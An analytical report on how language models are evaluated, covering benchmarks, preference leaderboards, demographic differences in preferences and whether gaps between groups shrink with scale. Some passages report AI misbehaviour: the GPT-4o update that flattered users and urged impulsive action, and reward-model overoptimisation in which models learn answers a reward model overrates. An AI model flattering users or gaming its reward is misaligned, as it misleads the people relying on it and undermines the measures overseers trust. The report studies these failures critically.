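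Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks and more grounds for rejection than the previous version. It also checks for work a careful programmer would do unasked, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the request mentions only one place. Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score at launch, 45.5%. On the previous version, Grok 4.7, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder 1.0 had all scored between 47.0% and 47.6%, within eight points of Opus. Under the stricter standards they scored between 24.3% and 28.6%, at least 16 points behind it. The order changed too, with SWE-2 falling from third to sixth among the eight models.

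FrontierCode gives a solution zero if it has any fault on the maintainer's list, and otherwise a weighted score for quality, so its scores are not acceptance rates. Maintainers wrote the standards in advance, but automatic tests and AI graders apply them. This makes the benchmark better informed by maintainers' standards, but it doesn't replace asking a maintainer. METR did ask maintainers in its study, but only about a hypothetical decision on old problems.

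### Length, style and flattery

Preferences have weaknesses of their own as a metric. In *RSI Arena*, the longer answer won 72% of the 999 votes in which the two answers differed in length and the voter chose one of them. The usual correction, style control, adds a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$\ln\frac{P(i \text{ beats } j)}{P(j \text{ beats } i)} = \beta_i - \beta_j + \gamma\,(s_i - s_j)$$

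Here $s$ is a feature of the answer such as its length, and $\gamma$ is how much voters seem to favour it. The strengths $\beta$ then estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same style. Controlling for style narrowed the gap between the best and worst of the ten models from 365 to 208 points, which lowers the best model's expected win rate against the worst from 89% to 77%.

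Correcting for style can also remove real quality. A longer answer may win because it includes a step that the shorter one left out, and clear headings may help people find what they need. The votes alone can't show how much of the effect of length comes from padding. If style control hardly changes a ranking, style probably doesn't explain it, but a large change shows only that the ranking depends on whether style should count.

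Flattery is harder to correct for, because counting words or headings does not detect it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version praised users excessively, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually full account of how this happened.

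Among other changes, the developers had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. They believe the changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The update did well on the company's benchmarks, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the formal tests measured flattery. The company released the update because of the users' positive response, and later called this the wrong decision.

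Benchmarks and preferences agreed in this case, and OpenAI concluded that both had missed the problem. A thumbs-up records a reaction to one reply, so OpenAI was not necessarily overruling its users when it rejected the flattering version they had chosen. Someone who enjoys hearing that their business plan is brilliant may feel differently after losing their savings. In its first statement, which a member of its user forum reproduced as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* adds that no single default personality could suit all of the 500 million people using ChatGPT each week.

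### Selective reporting on Chatbot Arena

Companies can also raise a rating by choosing which results to publish. Singh and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena let companies test several unreleased versions of a model privately and publish only the best one. Meta had tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4. Each rating contains some luck, so the highest of several ratings tends to be too high:

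$$E[\max(\hat\beta_1,\dots,\hat\beta_N)] > E[\hat\beta_k]$$

In one test, researchers entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries received ratings of 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

The researchers and Arena's operators disagree about the size of the effect. The researchers' simulations produced gains of 50 to 100 points, though the paper's figures vary from place to place. Arena replied that these figures depended on an amount of variation the researchers had picked arbitrarily. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each, and said even this disappears as new votes come in. It also pointed out that the margins of error of the two identical entries overlapped.

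The published margins of error, about 21 points either way, allow a rough check. They imply a standard error of about 11 points, so the best of 27 equally good versions would score about two standard errors, or 21 points, too high before any new votes. A 21-point gap corresponds to a win rate of 53%, which hardly matters to someone choosing a chatbot but could move a model up several places on a crowded leaderboard.

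When the tested versions really differ, choosing the best one gives voters a model they prefer, which Arena regards as a benefit of testing. Singh and colleagues worry that companies will learn to please Arena's voters without making their models better at anything else. They trained models on different mixtures of data and found that raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but had little benefit on other tasks. Arena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge, so the experiment doesn't show how human voters would have responded. Several of the study's researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

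### What happens when developers optimise a rating

GPT-4o's flattery is an example of Goodhart's law. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how the law works in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). The second model in InstructGPT's training, which predicted people's rankings, was a reward model. A language model trained this way learns to write answers that the reward model rates highly, including answers it rates highly by mistake.

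Measuring the damage would have needed an enormous number of human ratings, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices. One of their two methods of optimisation was best-of-$n$, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and a program keeps the one that the smaller reward model rates highest. They measured how far this moves the output from the original model's by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-$n$ it is

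$$\text{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Writing $d$ for the square root of this divergence, they found that the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ reflects how well the reward model works at first and $\beta$ how quickly its mistakes take over. The score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and then falls. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, true quality is 0.83 for the best of 10 answers and peaks at 1.00 for the best of about 148. For the best of 60,000 it is only 0.66, even though the smaller reward model rates that answer highest of all. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

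Their other method was reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. The curve had a similar shape:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

In both cases the measured score could keep improving while the true score got worse, which is the failure that Diaz and Madaio's two inequalities allow.

Random errors in the ratings can't fully explain the decline. If the reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed and equally variable, then true quality still rises, on average by half as much as the score. A decline requires another cause, such as a reward model that has learned to favour a feature like length or agreement, which improves ordinary answers but makes them worse when taken to extremes.

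Larger reward models and more preference data raised the peak gold score and reduced the fall after it. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score started to fall at almost the same point as a smaller model's. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the effect of the amount of preference data, so a developer can't use their results to calculate how many comparisons are enough.

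The gold model only imitated human raters, so the experiment can't show where the peak lies for real people. The shape of the curve does seem general. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, with GPT-4's judgements treated as the true measure of quality. Correcting for response length didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

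### Which to trust when they disagree

Benchmark scores agree best with people's preferences when the models differ a lot in ability and the benchmark tasks resemble what voters ask for, in the voters' own language. Agreement is weaker between models of similar ability. Post-training can also matter more than size, as when raters preferred the small InstructGPT to the much larger original GPT-3.

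When benchmark scores and people's judgements conflict, which to trust depends partly on whether those people can recognise a good answer. Readers are the best judges of whether an explanation is clear to them or a letter has the right tone, so a benchmark that ranks models differently is probably measuring something else. But most readers can't check a drug dose or a long calculation, so a well-made accuracy test is a better guide for those. Code often needs both kinds of evidence, because tests can show that a program works, but an experienced maintainer is more likely to notice that it will be hard to change later.

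A higher preference rating or benchmark score is weaker evidence of improvement if the developer trained the model on votes from the same site or on similar questions, respectively. A gain on a measure that training did not target is more convincing. If training targeted both, a buyer would do better to consult experts who have used the model for some time, or to measure what people achieve with it.

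## How much user groups differ in the outputs they prefer

An overall win rate on Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) can hide disagreement between groups of voters, and the published votes don't identify the voters. Several research teams have therefore recruited people whose age, country or values they could record.

### Age, ethnicity and politics

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) describe HUMAINE, a study that compared 28 models. They recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK through Prolific, a company that finds and pays research participants. The sample had 22 strata, defined by country, age, ethnicity and political allegiance. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models for at least three turns. Participants then chose a winner or a tie on five dimensions: task performance, communication style, how smoothly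 the model adapted, trust and safety, and overall preference.

A 25-year-old Hispanic Democrat belongs to three groups at once, so a simple count of votes can't show which of them explains a preference. Petrova and colleagues extended the Bradley–Terry formula to separate the effects. The advantage of model $i$ over model $j$ for a given person is

$$\eta = (\theta_i - \theta_j) + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{3}}(u_i - u_j), \qquad u_i = u_i^{\text{age}} + u_i^{\text{ethnicity}} + u_i^{\text{politics}}$$

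Here $\theta$ is a model's general strength, and each $u$ is how much more or less a group likes the model than its general strength would predict. The fitting procedure keeps each $u$ close to zero unless the votes give good evidence for a larger value, which helps prevent a few chance votes from distorting the estimates for small groups. The formula assumes that the three effects add up. In the UK this is doubtful for politics and ethnicity, because particular combinations of the two accounted for half of the variation in how often people declared a tie. However, some of those combinations had very few votes, such as 26 from Black supporters of Reform UK.

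Preferences differed most by age. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Among people aged 18 to 34, Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first in the US and second in the UK, but among those aged 55 and over it ranked fifth and tenth. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with older people and ranked first overall. It also ranked first on all five dimensions, although at one point the paper lists a DeepSeek model first for communication style.

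If two groups ranked 28 models at random, their ranks would differ by 9.3 places on average, so a shift of 2.8 places still indicates a lot of agreement. Petrova and colleagues give no margin of error for the shifts. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, so they could change places by chance.

People declared a tie 65% of the time on trust and safety but 10% on overall preference. The safety ties don't necessarily mean the models are equally safe, since conversations about sport or cooking rarely test safety. Older people declared more ties overall, 12.5% compared with 9.7% for the youngest group.

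All three researchers work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in showing that it matters who takes part in a study. But the company's later report, *The State of HUMAINE*, makes the differences look smaller. It covers 51 models and data up to June 2026, and reports that demographics explain only about 1% of how people judge.

A small difference in preferences can make two groups rank models in opposite orders, even when group membership explains little of the variation in individual choices. Suppose young people prefer model A to model B by 55% to 45%, and an equal number of older people prefer B by the same margin. The correlation between age and choice is only 0.10, so age explains 1% of the variation in choices. Knowing a voter's age would raise the chance of guessing their choice correctly from 50% to only 55%.

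### Languages on Arena

Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, argue that groups differ much more than this. They analysed about 89,000 Arena votes in which the voter chose a winner, covering 52 models and 116 languages, along with about 19,000 ties. They fitted one set of ratings to all the votes, then separate sets for each language, language family and type of task, and for combinations of these. They conclude that the single global ranking is largely misleading because it mixes groups with conflicting preferences, and that these groups divide mainly by language.

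The share of decisive votes that cancel out doesn't show whether user groups disagree. The paper gives this share as nearly two-thirds in one place and 72.28% in another, and defines only the second figure. By that definition, a vote cancels if someone else made the opposite choice between the same two models. If 100 people split 64 to 36, the 36 votes for the loser offset 36 of the votes for the winner, so 72 cancel. Votes cancel in any close contest, and a contest can be close even if every voter has the same mild preference and sometimes chooses the other way.

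The paper also describes the top 50 models as statistically indistinguishable, with win rates of at most 53%. That figure comes from a 50-point rating gap on Arena's website, but the usual Elo formula converts 50 points to a 57% win rate. The 52 models that Moondra and colleagues analysed have global ratings from 867 to 1144. Even by the conversion that gives 53%, the top model should beat the bottom one 67% of the time.

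Moondra and colleagues' main evidence for the importance of language is the spread of the ratings, the gap between the best and worst model. A wide spread suggests that voters agree about which models are better. They report that grouping votes by language increased the spread by two orders of magnitude, which would take it from 277 points globally to nearly 28,000. By the paper's conversion table, a gap of 2,000 points already gives the better model a 99% chance of winning, so a gap of 28,000 would require more agreement than any real group of voters is likely to show.

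Small groups are a more likely explanation. Moondra and colleagues fitted ratings to every group with at least 50 votes. Each vote compares two models, so 50 votes give each of the 52 models about two comparisons. If every vote were a coin toss, about 13 models would win both comparisons and about 13 would lose both. The Bradley–Terry formula has no finite best rating for a model that never loses, because a higher rating always fits its record slightly better. The ratings in a small group can therefore spread very widely even when its voters have no preferences.

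Moondra and colleagues compared the language groups with randomly chosen groups of votes, which had a much smaller spread. This would be good evidence if the random groups were as small as the language groups, but the paper doesn't give their sizes. Ratings fitted by task also had a small spread, but this doesn't show that task matters less than language, because group size alone could produce the difference. The ten task categories average at least 8,900 decisive votes each, while the 116 languages average fewer than 800.

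The paper's proposed remedy is a "portfolio", a small set of rankings chosen so that at least one covers each vote. A ranking covers a vote if it gave the actual winner a high enough chance of winning, apparently at least 65% for the main result. Five rankings covered over 96% of votes, while the global ranking covered 21%. A greedy algorithm picked the five from 389 candidates by repeatedly adding the ranking that covered the most remaining votes. At the 65% threshold, it picked the rankings for Thai, Dutch creativity prompts, Japanese mathematics, Arabic code and Romanian questions requiring specialist knowledge.

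This result is much weaker than it looks. Imagine five rankings that put the models in random order but always predict the winner with great confidence. Each would be right about half the votes, so the chance that at least one of them covers a given vote is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^5 \approx 97\%$$

The coverage result from Moondra and colleagues doesn't show that voters fall into five groups with different tastes. Two rankings would be enough to cover every vote if one were the exact reverse of the other. The global ranking has low coverage partly because an accurate ranking gives two nearly equal models about a 50% chance each, and then it covers nobody's vote. Moondra and colleagues also measured coverage on the same votes they had used to fit the rankings, and they counted an English vote as covered if the Thai ranking predicted it.

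They also chose sets of models instead of rankings. Under a stricter threshold, one set of six covered 39% of votes, while the top six models in the global ranking covered 21%. Three of the global top five are versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so almost any more varied set would offer voters more choice. The calculation also relies on the same 389 rankings.

Language may still matter a lot. Grok 4 ranked third overall but last in the Afro-Asiatic language family, which includes Arabic and Hausa. Basque speakers' preferences have also matched benchmarks in Basque far better than benchmarks in Spanish. Researchers could measure how much language matters by fitting a ranking to half of the votes in each language, using it to predict the other half, and repeating this with random groups of the same size for comparison.

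One version of Magistral Medium ranked near the top of HUMAINE, and first among young Americans, but came last of the 52 models in the Arena data. The two studies used different settings and compared it with different models, and HUMAINE required longer conversations. Even so, the difference between these two methods of collecting votes was far larger than any difference between age groups within HUMAINE.

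### Regions and professions

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited more widely for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Their 1,500 participants were born in 75 countries. They included about 300 people from the US and about 300 from the UK, with each sample matching the country's adult population by age, gender and ethnicity. All participants spoke English, and the full sample was disproportionately white, Western and educated. Each participant was asked to hold six conversations in late 2023: two on any subject, two on something related to their values, and two on something controversial where they lived. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a sliding scale. Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by which answer scored higher within each conversation, so they didn't have to assume that people in every country use the scale the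 same way.

Rankings varied by region. Compared with their overall ranks, Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans, a small Llama model seven places lower in Asia and a small Mistral model seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences are likely to be chance. Only about 900 participants came from outside the two national samples, so many of the regional groups were probably not much larger than 100. When the researchers repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the results were so noisy that the top ten models were almost equally favoured.

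Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when a small group chooses one model for everyone. In the US sample, letting 100 white people choose worked at least as well for the whole population as letting a representative 100 choose, but it left non-white people worse off. No model satisfied most people. When Americans saw the most popular model alongside three others picked at random, they preferred it at most 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance.

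Group differences were very small in a narrower field. In *Creativity Benchmark*, Bhat, Browne and Bingemann (2025) asked 678 advertising and marketing professionals to compare short campaign ideas and consumer insights that 16 models had written for 100 brands. From 11,012 comparisons, they estimated that the best model would beat the worst only 61% of the time. Australian and British participants tended to favour DeepSeek Chat, while Americans favoured OpenAI's o3, but the differences were modest. The models' ranking did not change significantly with participants' age or gender.

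This is evidence that people in one profession, judging the same kind of work, can have similar preferences across age and gender. It isn't strong evidence, because disagreement is hard to detect when everyone finds the models nearly equal. Bhat and colleagues warn that model rankings within subgroups may be unstable. They work for Springboards.ai and advise buyers to put less weight on small differences in rank than on cost, speed and how well a tool fits their work.

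### Values within countries

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Meta and their collaborators designed a survey to find differences in values. They and the polling company YouGov surveyed 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants read everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help talking to their mother, and chose among four answers. One was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3, and for most requests the other three represented the two ends and the middle of a scale of values.

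The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel developed the scales. One runs from traditional values, such as religion, family ties and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, such as economic and physical security, to self-expression values, such as tolerance, equality and participation in decisions. Zhang and colleagues found that people within each country differed considerably on both scales, but the scales did not explain differences between countries. They suggest this is because the study used everyday requests, whereas Inglehart and Welzel based the scales on questions about subjects such as God, abortion and national pride.

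The survey probably overstates how much people differed. Each participant saw 20 requests, including about seven for each of these two scales. The main analysis excluded default answers, which Americans chose 61% of the time, leaving fewer than three choices per scale for a typical American. If people picked at random among the other three answers, their averages could fall anywhere from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.25, so a sample of people with no consistent values would still look quite varied.

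The same problem affects the paper's best-known figure, that the English answers of 21 models match the preferences of only 41% of people. The models' scores are averages over many answers, while each person's score is based on only a few, so some people will fall outside the models' range by chance.

How often people chose the default answers also varied by country, which the main analysis leaves out. Americans chose them 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. Poor machine translation can't explain the gap, because professional translators prepared every version. Differences in values might explain it, but so might careless clicking, which would bring a country's rate closer to 25%.

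When models supply all the answers, as in PRISM or on Arena, a vote may hide differences in values. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that people can't choose a viewpoint that none of the answers contains. Zhang and colleagues found that when a model wrote four answers to the same everyday request, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average, and at least one expressed survival values 30% of the time. Asking a model for four answers that represent diverse values raised these figures to 60% and 53%.

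They used this method to build a public dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people disagree about the same answers. They can't do this with PRISM because its participants wrote their own prompts.

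### Individual taste and inconsistency

If groups explain little, the remaining disagreement might come from individual taste. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by inviting 530 PRISM participants back after two years. The researchers had used the original ratings to train two versions of a small Llama model, one on everyone's preferences together and one that also adapted to each person. Participants talked to both without knowing which was which, and also to the original model and a version given a description of the user.

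When comparing opening answers, people preferred the individually adapted model 31.8% of the time, the model trained on pooled preferences 28.5%, the original 22.0% and the model with the description 17.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning what people in general liked. After full conversations, participants said they would pay about 10 cents a week more for the individually adapted model than for the pooled one. Another method of adapting models, or more data on each person, might have produced a larger difference.

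Some apparent differences in taste come from individual users judging inconsistently. Participants in *PRISM-X* rated and ranked the four conversations they had just had. Their ratings and rankings agreed on the best model only 68.8% of the time, although the same person was judging the same text within minutes. When two people choose different models, part of the reason may be that either could have answered differently on another try.

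People have some lasting preferences. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalysed the original PRISM ratings and found that participants differed consistently in how much they rewarded certain features, especially length. Those who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight when they rated other conversations. Yet information about the individual improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better statistical model of everyone's choices improved them by 1.11 points. The median participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate individual tastes well, so the small gain doesn't mean that people's tastes differ little.

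### Three causes of disagreement

Two groups can prefer different models because they use them for different tasks, because the models write better in one group's language, or because the groups value different things. Suppose group $g$ makes a share $s_{g,t}$ of its requests for task $t$, and prefers model A to model B with probability $p_{g,t}$ on that task. Model A's overall win rate in the group is

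$$W_g = \sum_t s_{g,t}\,p_{g,t}$$

Differences in tasks change $s$, while differences in language or values change $p$.

Two groups can rank models differently because they make different requests, even if everyone agrees on which answer to each request is better. Suppose both groups prefer model A's answers to 70% of programming requests and model B's answers to 70% of personal advice requests. If 80% of one group's requests are about programming and the rest are about personal advice, that group prefers A $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 62\%$ of the time. If only 20% of the other group's requests are about programming, it prefers A 38% of the time. Separate leaderboards would rank A first for the first group and B first for the second.

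In PRISM, how well a model did varied with the subject of the conversation, and the subjects varied with participants' age. Zephyr did well in conversations about controversial subjects but not in those where participants could choose any subject, while Anthropic's Claude 2 had the opposite pattern. Older participants asked about elections and travel more often than younger ones did. HUMAINE also let people choose their topics, so some of its age differences may come from differences in topic. Researchers can rule this out by giving everyone the same prompts, as the marketing study and the YouGov survey did.

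The language of a conversation changes the answers people judge. A model trained on little Thai may write clumsy Thai, so a Thai speaker may rate it lower than an English speaker does, even if both have the same standards. Language can also change the values a model expresses. In English, all 21 models that Zhang and colleagues tested leaned towards secular and self-expression values, while in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values. When they asked a small Llama model to introduce a paper on Wikipedia, the English introduction praised inclusivity and civic engagement, while the Hindi one mentioned free access, neutrality and saving time.

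The Arena votes therefore can't show whether speakers of different languages want different things or are just reading different answers. Randomly assigning bilingual readers to one language or the other would be one way to find out. The YouGov survey came close to this design. Half of its Indian participants read the answers in Hindi and half in English, but they chose the language themselves, so the two halves may have differed in other ways.

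When people judge the same answer to the same request in a language they read well, the disagreement that remains is about values. In one part of PRISM, seven religious and seven irreligious participants had asked nearly the same question, whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues found that preferences still differed, though 14 people are too few to show how much of this was due to religion. In PRISM's opening survey, participants mostly agreed that answers should be factual, well written and helpful, giving these qualities average scores of 87 to 90 out of 100. They gave an average score of 54 to having a model reflect their own values, with individual scores spread widely across the scale.

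For everyday requests, differences in task and language could explain much of the difference between groups, even if the groups agree on what makes a good answer. Better Thai would please Thai speakers without making answers worse for anyone else, and better programming would do the same for people who need it. But if a condolence message mentions God, one person may find it comforting and another intrusive. Both may be judging it accurately, and a model can please both only by writing them different messages.

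## Whether the gap between groups grows with scale

Differences between groups at one moment don't show whether the gap widens as models grow. Larger models might learn enough about everyone to serve all groups about equally well, or they might improve mainly for the people who supply most of the data. Diaz and Madaio argue that adding data makes a metric more likely to mismeasure a model's quality for some group.

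### The argument in four steps

Their argument runs as follows:

1. The value of a metric depends on which people are in the evaluation sample.
2. Larger samples contain more groups.
3. Groups can hold incompatible ideas of quality.
4. The risk that one metric misjudges quality for some group therefore grows with the amount of data.

They conclude that scaling laws are incomplete at best, and that models may not keep improving for everyone.

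A metric clearly depends on the sample, but more on who is in it than on its size. *Sample-Size Scaling of the African Languages NLI Evaluation* (2026) found that as researchers tested two models on more questions, measured accuracy rose in some languages and fell in others. If the added questions were randomly selected from the same kind, the expected accuracy would be the same at every sample size. A steady trend therefore means that the later questions were different or that the trend arose by chance.

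Larger samples also contain more groups. If a group makes up one person in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 people has about a 10% chance of including any of its members, while a sample of 100,000 almost certainly includes some. But the group's expected weight in the average is one in 10,000 for both sample sizes.

A more serious problem is that scaling studies enlarge the training data but usually keep the same test set, because losses on different texts aren't comparable. Gopher and Chinchilla answered the same MMLU questions, although Chinchilla had trained on more than four times as many tokens. Diaz and Madaio acknowledge that benchmarks have a fixed size. Their argument fits better when developers set aside a fixed percentage of a growing dataset for testing, or evaluate a product on data from its users.

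The claim that groups can hold incompatible ideas of quality has reasonable support, though much of the evidence Diaz and Madaio cite concerns values in general. For example, Awad and colleagues asked millions of people in 233 countries and territories whom a self-driving car should kill in an accident, and found substantial cultural differences. Sambasivan and colleagues found that fairness in India depends on caste and religion in ways that Western measures leave out. People seem to differ less in what they want from everyday chatbot answers.

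The conclusion can be true but matter little, because adding groups can make a metric more likely to fail at least one of them without increasing the expected share of people affected. Suppose a metric has a 5% chance of misjudging quality for any given group, independently of the others. The chance that it misjudges quality for at least one group is 40% with ten groups and over 99% with a hundred. If the groups are equal in size, the expected share of people affected is 5% in both cases. A larger sample doesn't create the disagreement either. The metric is wrong for a group whether or not the test set includes members of that group, but including them gives researchers a chance to notice.

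As evidence that scale does harm, Diaz and Madaio cite studies in which larger models wrote more toxic text, gave less truthful answers or were worse at detecting biased language. These results concern model size rather than the amount of data, and such trends have sometimes reversed in still larger models. Each study also applied one metric to everyone, whereas the thesis is about groups that need different metrics. The studies do show that one quality can decline while another improves. Scaling would then help a group that cared mostly about fluency and hurt one that cared mostly about truthfulness, but Diaz and Madaio have to assume that such groups exist.

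### New users and an old test

Diaz and Madaio's remarks about early adopters contain a good reply to the point about fixed test sets. They describe a product's spread as a series of populations, each containing the one before. A test set that represented the users at launch will represent later populations less and less well.

Take the invented example in which a larger model is more accurate but more brusque, so that quality rises by 0.115 for group A and falls by 0.06 for group B. If group B makes up a share $s$ of the users, the average change in quality is

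$$0.115(1-s) - 0.06s = 0.115 - 0.175s$$

With 5% of users in group B, the average gain is 0.106. Once group B exceeds about 66% of users, the larger model is worse on average. The accuracy metric rises by 0.15 in either case.

This supports a version of the conclusion, but the risk comes from a wider public, not from a larger training set. The two often grow together because companies that train larger models usually want more users. But a company would have the same problem if it released an unchanged model in a new country, and would not if it trained on ten times the data for the same users.

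### A falling average with a rising loss

The average loss can hide a decline for a group of people just as it can for a kind of text, even when the test set includes everyone in the right proportions. Suppose 95% of the test text comes from group A and 5% from group B. A new model lowers the loss on group A's text from 2.0 to 1.8 and raises it on group B's from 3.0 to 3.1. The overall loss goes from

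$$0.95 \times 2.0 + 0.05 \times 3.0 = 2.05$$

to

$$0.95 \times 1.8 + 0.05 \times 3.1 = 1.865$$

Group B's loss could have risen by as much as 3.8 nats, to 6.8, before the average stopped falling. Its perplexity would then have risen from about 20 to about 900.

The gains from data diminish under a power law, which slightly reduces this danger. If group A's loss fell by only 0.02, a rise of 0.38 for group B would cancel it in the average loss. Reporting the two losses separately would reveal the problem at any size, as long as the developer knows which texts come from group B.

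### What counts as a wider gap

In that example, the gap between the groups grows from 1.0 to 1.3 nats because one group does worse. A gap can also grow while both groups improve, or shrink because the better-served group does worse. Whether the gap grows may also depend on the unit used to measure it.

*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tests models on school mathematics in several languages. It reports results in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. Doubling a model's size raised the log-odds by 0.99, about four times the 0.25 gained from doubling the amount of web text in a language. The log-odds were roughly 1.57 lower in Marathi than in a better-resourced language, so by this estimate a model has to be about three times larger to do as well in Marathi.

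If that handicap stays the same as models grow, accuracy in the two languages would develop like this:

| Better-resourced language | Marathi | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 8 |
| 50% | 17% | 33 |
| 90% | 65% | 25 |
| 98% | 91% | 7 |

The gap in accuracy first widens and then narrows, even though Marathi speakers always need a model three times larger for the same accuracy. Two studies can therefore disagree about whether a gap widens or narrows with scale because one tested weak models and the other strong ones. The table also gives some reason for optimism about easy tasks, where models eventually do well in both languages.

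### Gaps that narrowed

In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind trained models that learn to match pictures with text. They used datasets of 1, 10 and 100 billion image-text pairs from the web, with the smaller datasets sampled randomly from the largest. Each model was trained on 100 billion examples in total, so the 10-billion-pair dataset was repeated ten times and the 1-billion-pair dataset a hundred times. This kept training compute equal and isolated the effect of having more distinct data.

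Increasing the dataset from 10 to 100 billion pairs made no significant difference on Western-centred benchmarks ($p = 0.9$), but it improved results on tests of cultural diversity ($p = 0.002$). The largest model's error rate fell from 25.6% to 24.9% on ImageNet, and from 59.1% to 53.7% when it had to work out where household photographs came from. Wang and colleagues attribute such gains partly to rare cultural concepts, which appear too seldom in a smaller dataset for a model to learn them. These results come from different tasks, so they aren't a direct comparison of how well a model serves different people. Recognising where a photograph was taken may also be of little use to the people who live there.

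The language results are more direct evidence because the task is the same in every language. In one test, the models had to find the right caption for a picture. As the data grew from 1 to 10 to 100 billion image-text pairs, the largest model's error rate fell from 88% to 61% to 57% in Bengali, and from 29% to 23% to 22% in German. The gap between the two languages shrank from 59 percentage points to 35. Across the whole test, languages with little training text gained more from the last tenfold increase than the others. Low starting scores don't seem to explain this, since Wang and colleagues found only a weak relation between a language's score and its gain.

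The gap has also narrowed in translation. *M-GATE* (2026) reports that average scores rose from 0.33 to 0.51 over successive model releases for low-resource languages, those with little text available for training, and from 0.82 to 0.85 for high-resource languages. The high scores had less room to rise, but the shortfall from a perfect score also shrank more for low-resource languages (27%) than for high-resource ones (17%). These trends are by release date, so they reflect better data and post-training as well as larger models.

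The choice of training languages can narrow a gap without a larger model. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) varied the number of languages in post-training. In all but the smallest model, low-resource languages gained most from adding more languages, while high-resource languages tended to level off.

### Gaps that persisted

Wang and colleagues say that training on 100 billion examples reduces differences in performance between groups. Their results support this for regions, where the largest model's gap in recognising everyday objects fell from 3.6 points with 1 billion examples to 3.0 with 10 billion and 2.7 with 100 billion. They support it much less for income. The same model recognised objects far more often in photographs from the richest households than in those from the poorest, by 32.2, 33.0 and 32.1 points at the same three dataset sizes. This gap rose slightly in the medium-sized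 model and shrank noticeably only in the smallest, from 32.5 to 29.0 points.

Larger language models have not clearly narrowed the gap between English and other languages either. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) compared models' answers to the same questions in English and in the original language. Its analysis of model size used only questions that were not about a particular region, to separate the effect of language from that of local knowledge. Larger open-weight models were more accurate, but there was no reliable evidence that the gap narrowed. It may still have changed by an amount too small to distinguish from noise.

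One possible reason is that languages respond similarly to scale but have very different amounts of text. For *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran 774 training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. When they trained separate models for English, French, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili, the loss curves were nearly parallel. The Hindi and Swahili curves worsened only at the far end, where training repeated the same text many times. Parallel curves mean that no language in this group is inherently harder to improve, but also that languages that start behind do not catch up with scale.

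*Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper that introduced Gopher, gave the first evidence on dialects of English. It measured perplexity on tweets written in language associated with African Americans and with white Americans. Perplexity was higher on the first set at every model size. It fell at about the same rate on both sets as models grew, so the gap did not close.

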